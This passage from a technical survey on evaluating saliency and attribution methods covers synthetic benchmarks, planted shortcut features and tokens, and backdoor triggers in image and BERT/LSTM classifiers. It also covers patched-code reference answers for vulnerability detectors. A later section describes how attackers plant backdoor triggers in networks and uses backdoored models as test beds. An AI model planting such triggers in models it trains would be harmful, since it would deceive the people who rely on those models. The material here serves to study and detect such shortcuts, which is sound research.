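| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |

LORE, a rule-based method adapted to give feature scores, reached 0.784 on tables. Two versions of T-SHAP, a form of SHAP for time series, reached similarities of 0.386 and 0.424.

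The two scores rank the methods in nearly opposite orders on silhouettes. LIME has the lowest similarity and by far the best separation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into superpixels, which isolates the bird from the background. The methods can therefore find the bird but still assign the wrong importance to its parts. Finding the bird in a black-and-white picture takes no knowledge of the model, and the silhouette itself would probably also separate well if used as a map. Scoring it as a control, similar to those of Clark and colleagues, would have shown how much of LIME's 0.932 separation score to attribute to the method.

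Removing parts from the silhouettes is also less natural than removing them from the original full-colour images. Setting a wing's pixels to black leaves a hole wherever the wing was in front of the body, whereas the full-colour version shows the body behind it. In the time series, removing a wing usually changes the length of the outline, which shifts all later points in the sequence. Some of the change in the classifier's output may come from that shift.

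The near-perfect gradient on tables follows almost directly from the definition of the reference. The removal lowers a feature by a single step:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT used a baseline of zero, so they explain how the output would change if the feature fell to zero. They scored lower mainly because they measure a different quantity. KernelSHAP's sharp drop in score on time series is more informative, because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, and removing a single step from a smooth curve hardly changes anything.

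### Agreement between the rankings

The rankings agree only in part. The table compares five methods across four of the designs. Lower is better in the first column, which is an error, and higher is better in the others.

| Method | Hand-built cancellation test (error) | CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy | FunnyBirds, single removal: VGG16 / ResNet-50 / vision transformer | Silhouettes, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
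| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.380 |
| Input×gradient | 0.175 | 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.51 | – |
| Relevance propagation | – | 0.85 | – / – / 0.74 | – |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.55 / 0.70 | – |
| RISE | – | – | 0.73 / 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.343 |

Grad-CAM has the lowest score in CLEVR-XAI and the highest of the methods tested on VGG16 in FunnyBirds. Object size explains part of the difference, because Grad-CAM's coarse map spills over the edges of small objects. When Arras and colleagues considered only large objects, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Grad-CAM's score also depends on the network, falling from 0.75 to 0.55 in FunnyBirds when ResNet-50 replaced VGG16.

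Relevance propagation did well in CLEVR-XAI, and a different version made for transformers did well in FunnyBirds. Like every other method, it failed on the logical tasks. Integrated Gradients beat input×gradient in CLEVR-XAI, on all three FunnyBirds networks and on several of the hand-built ones. With a black image as the baseline, however, it would have lost in CLEVR-XAI. It also did slightly worse than input×gradient on the balanced pictures in *XAI-Units*. A method's record on one network and one kind of data is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform on another.

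The evidence about scores that need no reference answer is more consistent. Domeniconi and colleagues checked several of them against their own shapes dataset and FunnyBirds. One popular score, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that marks every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. On both datasets, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the known quality of the maps. Their own composite score, ARCC, did best on the shapes, but on the birds it was no better than ROAD, one of its three components.

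## Experiments with planted shortcuts and triggers

Researchers can create a reference answer for saliency maps on real data, such as photographs or documents, by planting one extra feature that predicts the label. A network trained on the altered data may learn this feature as a shortcut. If it does, a faithful saliency map should highlight the feature, and the experimenters know where it is because they placed it.

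### Planting a feature and checking that the network uses it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands, which a network had to sort by bone age. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a feature that is irrelevant to the task and has a known position, such as a small tag with a hospital's initials.
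2. Add it to the training images of one class only, here children before puberty.
3. Train the network on the altered images in the usual way.
4. Take images that have no tag and that the network assigns to other classes, add the tag, and count how many switch to the pre-puberty class.
5. Compute saliency maps for tagged images and compare them with the position of the tag.

The fourth step gives what they call the spurious score. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class and $c$ is the class tied to the tag, then

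$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big[\, \hat{y}(x \text{ with tag}) = c \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq c \,\big]$$

A network with a score above 0.85 counts as relying on the tag. The normal networks used for comparison must score below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature.

The argument depends on this fourth step. Without it, the experimenters can't rule out that the network ignored the tag, because the bones also predict the label in the training data. If the network did ignore the tag, a map that left it unmarked would be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. Its pictures of dogs and birds had backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and its designers assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues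 trained on these pictures was highly accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal.

Zhou and colleagues get their guarantee in another way, by making the original content useless. They keep each label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and only then plant a feature that follows the new label. In a two-class task, a classifier that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

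$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is no better than a coin toss. A network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must therefore be using the planted feature, since the probability of doing so by luck is below $10^{-43}$. The setup is less realistic, however, because a network trained on random labels has nothing to learn except the artefact, whereas a network in use probably combines a shortcut with real evidence.

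### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, keep the real task and mix in synthetic examples. They used three datasets: SST2 (short film-review texts of about 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Their planted tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", do not occur in the original texts, so no real example contradicts the shortcut. They tested three types:

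- With a single token, "#0" or "#1" alone gives the label.
- With a token in context, "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if a third special token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the ordered pair, some real texts also received only one of the two tokens and kept their original labels, so that a single token would not reliably predict the label.

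The trained networks were BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word). On test sets in which every example contained a shortcut, all the networks were at least 99.7% accurate. The same architectures trained on the original data should do no better than chance on these test sets, which rules out the possibility that the ordinary words give the label away. The table shows precision on SST2, measured over the top one or two tokens depending on the length of the shortcut.

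| Method and configuration | LSTM: single / context / pair | BERT: single / context / pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the components | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 |
| Input×gradient | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
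| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradient but reduce it to a score differently. A language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, so the gradient for one token is also a vector and has to be reduced to a single score. On BERT, using the vector's length gives almost perfect precision, but averaging its components gives less than half that, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study, which averaged the components, found that gradient methods identified single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

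Other details affected precision just as much. On IMDB, replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask symbol raised the precision of Integrated Gradients from 0.59 to 0.99 for single tokens. Increasing the integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. For LIME on BERT, replacing deleted words with the "unknown word" symbol instead of the mask symbol raised precision on SST2 from 0.62 to 0.88 for the token in context. No configuration was best on both networks. The length of the gradient was best on BERT for all three shortcuts, but on the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens when the shortcut needed both.

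Precision also may not reflect how badly a method misses. On the toxicity data, two ways of reducing the LSTM's gradient had precisions of 0.56 and 0.60 for the ordered pair. To find both halves of the shortcut, a reader would have to go through 13 tokens on average with the first and 21 with the second, even though the second was slightly more precise.

Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their network was more than 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. In a variant, only the articles in the first half of each review indicated the label. One network put almost all its attention on those articles, but over eleven training runs the articles' share of attention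 averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Someone who had trained only that one network would have concluded that attention identifies the words a classifier uses.

### Artefacts and triggers in images

For images, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species, assigned the labels at random and planted one of five artefacts: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks and examined the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all of the saliency should fall in the region that the artefact can affect. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there, but a uniform map would have averaged 40%, because the region covered that much of the image on average. The share of saliency in the region should also have risen as the networks became more accurate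 during training, but it did so consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.

They also varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds themselves became informative again. To decide how much credit the artefact should then get, they calculated Shapley values with two players, the affected region and the rest of the image, and accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect classifier the region's share is at least

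$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - r)\big]}{1 - \tfrac12} = 1.5 - r$$

The region should therefore get all of the attribution at $r = 0.5$ and at least half at $r = 1$. Many of the maps fell outside this range. The comparison is loose, though, because the bound concerns accuracy over a whole dataset, while each map explains the score of one prediction.

Other researchers borrow their planted feature from computer security. An attacker can train a backdoor into a network by adding a pattern, the trigger, to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. The network then behaves normally unless the trigger is present. Backdoors are useful for testing saliency maps because the trigger overrides whatever else is in the image. For example, if a network labels a harvester as a fish when a yellow square is present, the harvester is very unlikely to be the reason for that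 label.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, built 36 networks with planted triggers from three architectures and tested seven saliency methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. They drew a box around the most salient area and measured its intersection over union with the trigger. They then replaced the pixels inside the box with those from the original image and checked whether the network went back to predicting the correct class.

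The two measures often disagreed. On ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel square in the corner, Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.16, yet the replacement restored the correct class every time because the box covered the trigger and much more of the image. On VGG16 with a 40-pixel square, the overlap was almost the same, at 0.17, but the replacement worked for only 13% of the images because Grad-CAM had marked a small area inside the trigger.

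LIME had the best restoration rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several triggers, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it alone can uncover the whole trigger. But a box around the entire photograph would also restore the correct class, and LIME's boxes were sometimes far too large. For triggers of different shapes in the corner, LIME's boxes restored every image even though their overlap with the trigger was only 0.17 or 0.18. Occlusion and a related method did better with triggers in the corner than with triggers in random places, probably because the blocks of pixels they remove happened to line up with the corner. These results therefore depend partly on the size of the boxes and the position of the blocks, rather than on how accurately the methods explain the network.

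Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, try to remove such weaknesses in a benchmark called BackX. They propose four criteria for a fair benchmark:

- The test must not change the network. ROAR fails here because it retrains.
- The test inputs must resemble the training data, which ordinary removal tests violate.
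- The correct map must be known, so that one can verify an explanation. Human annotations meet this condition only in part.
- The score must respond when the map changes.

BackX's developers score it 3.5 out of 4 on the criteria, higher than any of the benchmarks they compare it with. None of the criteria covers how closely the planted feature resembles the shortcuts that networks learn in practice, which is the main weakness of triggers.

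BackX drops the box. It takes the top-ranked pixels one by one and replaces them with the corresponding pixels of the clean photograph. Let $x$ be the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ the image with the trigger, $\hat{x}$ the partly restored image and $f_y$ the score of the true class. The recovery is

$$\Delta_y = \frac{f_y(\hat{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})}$$

which is 0 if the replacement achieves nothing and 1 if it brings the score all the way back. A similar quantity tracks the attacker's class. Yang and colleagues want both because replacing a few sensitive pixels could wreck the attacker's class without restoring the true one. They acknowledge that a half-erased trigger may still be somewhat unfamiliar to the network, but it is much closer to the training data than a photograph full of grey holes.

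Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Methods that score each pixel separately generally beat Grad-CAM and related methods. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best on the small photographs, while Integrated Gradients and its variants did best on the traffic signs and were more stable overall. As with text, the settings mattered. Gradients worked better with absolute values, and Grad-CAM worked better when it explained the class probability instead of the raw score. The final ranking used the settings that suited each family of methods, so the methods were tuned and ranked on the same benchmark.

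BackX leaves out LIME and SHAP as unreliable and slow, so its ranking cannot confirm or refute the good result that Lin and colleagues reported for LIME. In both studies, multiplying Grad-CAM's coarse map by a pixel-level gradient map makes it better at locating triggers.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In all these tests, the evaluator knows what to look for, but an engineer checking a real model usually doesn't and may have no image that contains the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiment for this situation. Besides the hospital tag, they planted a pair of stripes and a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index, which is near 1 for images that look alike.

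The table shows how closely the saliency maps of tagged images resembled a reference map that marks only the tag. The normal network ignores the tag, so its maps should not resemble the reference map.

| Method | Bone age: relies on tag | Bone age: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
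| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the saliency maps look almost the same for networks that rely on the tag and networks that ignore it. The plain gradient even suggests slightly more reliance on the tag in the network that ignores it. Guided backpropagation detects the tag best on both tasks but also produces the strongest false alarms, as expected from a method that tends to bring out edges. With the blurred background, every method had difficulty showing that the network relied on it.

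The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty network was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, so the maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Telling participants about the possible shortcuts left the SmoothGrad median at 3. Only TCAV lowered the median to 2, and it requires the user to name the shortcut, because it tests a network's sensitivity to concepts that the user specifies.

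Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the measurements. In a toy task, they compared ideal maps with maps of pure noise. On the measure in the table above, the noise scored 0.965 and the ideal maps 1.000, so a high score is weak evidence that a map is good. However, Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The discrepancy may come from how the maps are scaled, since the index contains small constants that push it towards 1 when the values in both maps are tiny.

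Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier. They trained 100 networks with a planted artefact and 100 without, then trained the second classifier to identify from a single map which kind of network had produced it. They tested it on maps from 60 networks not used in its training. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on clean pictures from the class tied to the artefact, it was right between 84% and 90% of the time.

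The maps therefore contain information about the shortcut that people tend to miss. But the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it in words. The classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the same artefact, a collection that an engineer with one suspicious network would not have.

### An empty corner that the map highlights

The correct map is less obvious when the marker is missing. Birchfield (2026) gives a small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook that he had the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 write. Two networks learn to distinguish cats from automobiles using the same training photographs, 300 of each class. For the second network, every automobile photograph has a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. The table gives each network's accuracy and the share of test images in which the map's highest point falls inside that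 square.

| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient peak in corner | Grad-CAM peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without marker | marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marker | clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The square covers about 2% of the picture, so chance does not explain any of the high figures. The last row is surprising because both methods often highlight a corner that contains nothing unusual.

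Removing the marker lowers accuracy by 35 percentage points. If the test set has equal numbers of both classes and, as in training, only the automobiles carry the marker, this drop means that roughly 70% of the automobiles lose their correct label. The network labels those photographs "cat" because the corner is empty, so a map that highlights the corner is correct even though there is no marker to find.

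Zhou and colleagues make the same point more generally. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty top edge. They therefore count saliency as correct anywhere that any of the planted features could have appeared, and criticise earlier benchmarks for accepting only the place where a feature is present. The ideal maps of Cardozo and colleagues also mark where a missing stripe would have been, but only for images of the class tied to the stripe.

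When a saliency map highlights the corner of a clean image where a marker would appear, inserting the marker tests whether the highlight is correct. If the output changes, the network relies on that corner even in the clean image. If the output does not change, as with the normal networks of Adebayo and colleagues, the highlight is a false alarm whether or not a marker is visible. Greying out the corner of a clean image cannot test this, because there is no marker to remove. LIME has the same limitation, since it hides parts of an image and cannot add a missing watermark. This may be why Zhou and colleagues found that maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

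Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is not visible, but one small network and one marker are limited evidence for this. The engineer also still can't tell from a bright spot on an empty corner what the network had learned to detect there, and many people would dismiss the spot as noise.

### Partial use and unnaturally clean cues

Even after the fourth step, a network may rely on only part of what the experimenters planted. Lin and colleagues erased nearly all of a trigger, and the few remaining pixels still produced the attacker's class. As with the house motif in the graph benchmarks, a faithful map could then score poorly against the full trigger, both on overlap and on BackX's measure of the share of trigger pixels found. Zhou and colleagues' measure is less strict because it depends only on whether the saliency lies inside the region.

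The accuracy test for the two-token shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues has a similar gap. Their synthetic test texts always contain both tokens of an ordered pair, so a network that used only which one came first would also reach 100%. The stray tokens in the training data make this less likely, but the test does not rule it out. A stricter check would remove each token separately, as one could with the parts of a trigger, and record which removals change the output.

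Planted features are also cleaner than natural ones. A token that occurs nowhere else and always gives the right label is about as easy to learn as a shortcut can be. In the newsgroup data, by contrast, "Posting" was one of several header words associated with the class, alongside words that belonged to the topic. The evidence is mixed on whether a method that fails on planted features will also fail on subtler shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues found blur harder to detect than a tag, but in BackX the more visible triggers were not easier to locate, and Zhou and colleagues found no consistent effect of visibility except for SHAP on watermarks.

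Bastings et al. and Zhou et al. both recommend testing saliency methods before explaining a model, by planting a known shortcut in the same kind of data, training the same architecture on it, and keeping the method and settings that find the shortcut. This is sound advice, given how much the results changed between BERT and the LSTM, though it assumes that what works for the test network also works for the real one.

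All of these experiments used images or English text, and none tested a vulnerability detector or a traffic classifier. Zhou and colleagues expect the procedure to carry over easily to graphs, speech and time series, while Adebayo and colleagues are unsure whether their findings would hold for time series. Source code looks well suited to the procedure. One could give a local variable the same odd name in every vulnerable training function. Renaming it would leave a program that compiles and behaves as before, which makes this a cleaner intervention than painting over pixels. In network traffic, one could set a header field such as the time-to-live value, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through, to a fixed value for one application. The IPv4 header checksum would also change, so the reference answer would have to include both fields.

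## Source code: patched lines as the reference answer

For vulnerability detectors, researchers rarely need to plant flaws, because a software project's history keeps the code from before and after programmers fix a real one. The lines that the fix deleted or changed can serve as task ground truth for a saliency map of the old version.

### From a security fix to marked lines

*Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) describes the usual way to label vulnerable code. Researchers start from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and follow its links to the commit (a recorded set of changes to a project's code) that fixed each one. They label the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable and the new version as safe. Within the old version, they label the lines that the commit deleted or modified as the vulnerable lines. BigVul, the dataset used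 in most of the experiments below, contains code labelled this way from 348 open-source C and C++ projects.

Manual annotation can also rely on patches. For *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), two annotators reviewed 40 commits from Linux and OpenSSL and labeled a line vulnerable if the later fix deleted or modified it. They found 161 vulnerable lines among 33,480, so a line picked at random has about a 1 in 200 chance of being labeled vulnerable.

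The rule marks the lines changed to repair the flaw, which may not be where the flaw causes harm. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, give an example from SARD, a public collection of vulnerable test programs. A function reserves 50 bytes on line 3 and fills them on lines 4 and 5. Line 9 then tries to copy 99 bytes out of them. The recorded repair enlarges the buffer, so the reference answer is lines 3 to 5. If the repair had instead changed line 9 to copy only 50 bytes, the reference would have been line 9. The vulnerable function and the detector's output are the same in both cases, but a map that marks only line 9 fails against the first reference and matches the second perfectly. Where they can, Cheng and colleagues therefore keep both the fixing lines (3 to 5) and the triggering line (9) as separate references.

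### Errors in the reference

Many repairs add a missing check, such as a test that a pointer is not null, and delete nothing. The old version then has no line to mark. Ouchebara and Dupont counted 5,194 such fixes among 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions, or about a third. In 4,248 of them, comparing the two versions marks nothing. In the other 946, it marks harmless lines, for instance ones whose indentation changed when the programmer wrapped them in a new block. Fixes that only add code are most common for memory leaks (42%) and null-pointer errors (40%). Dropping these functions makes an evaluation underrepresent some of the most common flaws in C. Keeping them with an empty reference doesn't help, because every map then scores zero.

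Ouchebara and Dupont instead mark an existing statement that the new code protects. In one case the fix adds a null check, and they mark the call that uses the unchecked pointer. This gives a location to 99.3% of the functions that had none, but the locations vary in quality. For 54.5% of these functions, the link between the new code and the marked statement follows a specific pattern, such as a check and the use it guards. For 27.7% the link is only a shared name, and for 7.6% it is only the position in the code. A manual audit of these rules is still to come.

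Commits also mix security fixes with unrelated edits, so harmless functions get labeled "vulnerable". Ouchebara and Dupont cite manual audits that found only 25% of BigVul's vulnerable labels correct. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites another audit, in which Risse and colleagues found real vulnerabilities in 39 of 100 BigVul functions. Zhang and Chen had AI agents try to trigger the flaw in all 35,849 functions that BigVul and two similar datasets label as vulnerable. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0% and left most of the rest undecided. These estimates differ widely, but even the lowest error rate means that thousands of functions have marked lines and no apparent vulnerability. *R+R* (2025) also lists incomplete patches as a source of error, along with flaws that programmers can fix only by moving code, where no single line is wrong.

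Sometimes the cause of a vulnerability lies outside the function. One SARD function copies 100 bytes into a buffer that it receives from its caller. This is safe only if the buffer is large enough, so the same text appears in the dataset under both labels. Cheng and colleagues relabelled such functions as vulnerable, although the code inside them can't justify that label.

Finally, transformers have an input limit. The detectors that Pintore and colleagues tested read at most 510 tokens of a function, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test were longer. If the marked line comes after the limit, the detector never receives it, so its only correct saliency score is zero.

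### Detectors that read code as a graph

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested six explanation methods on four detectors that turn a function into a graph of connected program elements. They extended the reference answer beyond the patch by following the affected variables forward from the changed statements to the statement where the flaw takes effect.

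Their worked example is a function from an image decoder. Line 11 stores a height as a signed integer, so the value can become negative. The check on line 13 then fails to enlarge the buffer, and line 19 writes outside it. The fix changes only the type on line 11, but the extended reference contains lines 11, 13, 14, 15 and 19. GNNExplainer, a learned-mask method for graphs, marked lines 1, 2, 4, 10, 11, 15 and 21. The two sets share lines 11 and 15 and contain ten distinct lines in total, so the intersection over union is 0.2.

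Hu and colleagues also used a simpler score, which counts a map as correct if it includes any statement that the patch changed. By this score, all six methods were correct on this function, although one had marked 11 of its 22 lines. Over the whole dataset, no method reached 70% on either score, even when it could mark the top 20% of each graph's nodes. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT did best. Maps from different methods for the same prediction overlapped by less than 35% on average.

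The detectors may explain much of this. Their precision was only 52% to 54%, with recall between 74% and 86%. Hu and colleagues trained them on BigVul's vulnerable functions and the corresponding safe ones. If the test data also paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 67%, higher than any of the four detectors achieved. On that assumption, IVDetect caught 86% of the vulnerable functions and, given its precision, also flagged about 78% of the repaired ones. It must then have flagged both versions in at least 64% of the pairs, or about three quarters of the vulnerable functions it caught. For the other three detectors, the minimum for that last share is between a half and 70%. In these pairs the detector gave the same answer with and without the patch, so there was little reason to expect a faithful map to mark the patched lines.

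Hu and colleagues blame the poor results of perturbation-based methods on the detectors, which often misclassify an altered function. That complaint is fair if a map is meant to help someone find the flaw, but a map meant to explain the detector should mark even a harmless statement if removing it changes the prediction. Two of their other tests have the same ambiguity. When they retrained the detectors with slightly different settings, the maps from GNNExplainer, DeepLIFT and a graph version of relevance propagation overlapped with the old ones by less than 40% on average. When they renamed all the variables in a function, the overlap was at most about 60% for every method. They count both results against the explanation methods, but the retrained detectors may have relied on different statements, and a detector may well respond to variable names.

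Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, look for counterfactual explanations instead. Their method, CFExplainer, searches for a small set of connections in the graph whose removal turns the verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe". If $G$ is the original graph, $\tilde{G}$ the same graph with some connections weakened and $d$ the difference between them, it minimises

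$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \tilde{G}) + (1 - \alpha)\, d(\tilde{G}, G)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between changing the verdict and changing the graph as little as possible. The explanation consists of the eight connections that the search weakened most.

Chu and colleagues scored the explanations against the statements that the commit deleted or modified. On four detectors, CFExplainer's explanations included at least one such statement in 54% to 61% of cases, compared with 53% to 61% for GNNExplainer, the best of the older methods. Precision was between 11% and 14% for every method, so the fix had not changed roughly six of every seven statements in an explanation. The study had no random baseline, but in Ouchebara and Dupont's dataset the median fix changes 7.8% of a function's statements, which suggests that a precision of 14% may not be far above chance.

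A second test, which did not use the patch, measured how often removing the explanation from the graph changed the verdict. CFExplainer did best, as expected, because it searches for such changes. Combining the two tests would have been useful. If removing an explanation changes the verdict, but the explanation contains none of the patched statements, that is evidence that the detector relied on something else, provided that the reduced graph still resembles real code.

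### Removal scores and faulty lines

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, covering ten explanation methods and seven detectors on both SARD and BigVul. They used a removal test, which they call fidelity, and recall in the top-ranked parts, which they call coverage. They also calculated the score of a random choice and the highest possible score. The table gives their results for VulDeePecker when each method selects seven tokens.

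| Method | SARD: drop in probability | SARD: fixing tokens covered | BigVul: drop in probability | BigVul: fixing tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Input×gradient | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Random tokens | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
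| Best possible | – | 0.83 | – | 0.23 |

On BigVul, altering the seven tokens that LIME ranks highest lowers the predicted probability by 0.39, compared with 0.01 for random tokens. But LIME's tokens cover no more of the patched lines than random tokens do. This could be because the detector relies on other code and LIME identifies that code correctly. It could also be because LIME only finds tokens whose alteration makes a function unlike those the detector was trained on.

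Fidelity also varied greatly between detectors and datasets. GNNExplainer scored highest of the graph methods on IVDetect but much lower on Devign. In the version of the test that keeps only the selected nodes, even random selections scored well on BigVul. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for evaluating explanations of vulnerability detectors. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that programmers cannot use fidelity to judge whether a map shows the flaw. Fidelity was not designed to measure that, and some of the variation may reflect real differences between the detectors.

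They also tried to measure reliance on irrelevant code without using saliency maps, by masking random sets of one to three parts. Among the cases where masking reversed a correct "vulnerable" verdict, between 43% and 90%, depending on the detector, involved neither a fixing line nor a triggering line. The detectors' verdicts can therefore depend on other code, at least when parts are masked. But the percentages are hard to interpret because most random sets miss the marked lines. If a tenth of the parts are marked, a single random part misses them 90% of the time.

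A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Cheng and colleagues selected SARD functions whose repaired versions had the same number of lines, so that the two classes differed mainly in the fixing lines, and retrained four detectors on them. For three of the detectors, they compared explanations before and after retraining, using only types of flaw where accuracy had hardly changed. If the explanation methods alone were responsible for poor coverage, retraining should not have helped. On the detector Reveal, the share of fixing statements among Grad-CAM's top five rose from 0.37 to 0.64. On TokenLSTM, which reads code as a sequence of tokens, the share of fixing tokens in SHAP's top seven rose from 0.21 to 0.34. But most shares changed little on IVDetect, and one learned-mask method got worse on Reveal.

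For the same three detectors, they masked whole lines. Before retraining, masking the fixing lines lowered TokenLSTM's probability of "vulnerable" by 0.53 on average, and masking the triggering lines lowered it by 0.14. So TokenLSTM depended heavily on the fixing lines in these artificial programs, even though SHAP's top seven tokens covered only 21% of them. Both findings can hold because the detector might need just one token, such as the buffer size.

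Finally, Cheng and colleagues took SARD functions that the detectors had correctly flagged as vulnerable and repaired them by hand, in ways that did not occur in the training data. The detectors classified only 10% to 32% of the repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the original repairs. They infer that the detectors had learned the usual repairs and not what makes code vulnerable. This is plausible, but one of the hand-made repairs they print is faulty. It shrinks the destination buffer to 50 bytes but keeps a later line that writes to the hundredth byte, so the function is still vulnerable. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

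### High accuracy and low alignment

Pintore and colleagues used patched lines to judge the detectors instead of the explanation methods. They trained three transformers (CodeBERT, CodeT5-Small and LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT) separately on BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul, which has stricter labels. They tested all nine models on the BigVul test set because their evaluation needs marked lines.

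They computed line scores for each model in four ways: from first-layer attention weights, from last-layer attention weights, by relevance propagation and by Integrated Gradients. Their measure, detection alignment, is the fuzzy Jaccard score between these line scores and the marked lines, averaged over all vulnerable functions, with a zero for each function the detector misses.

| Trained on | Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | Relevance propagation | Integrated Gradients |
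|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
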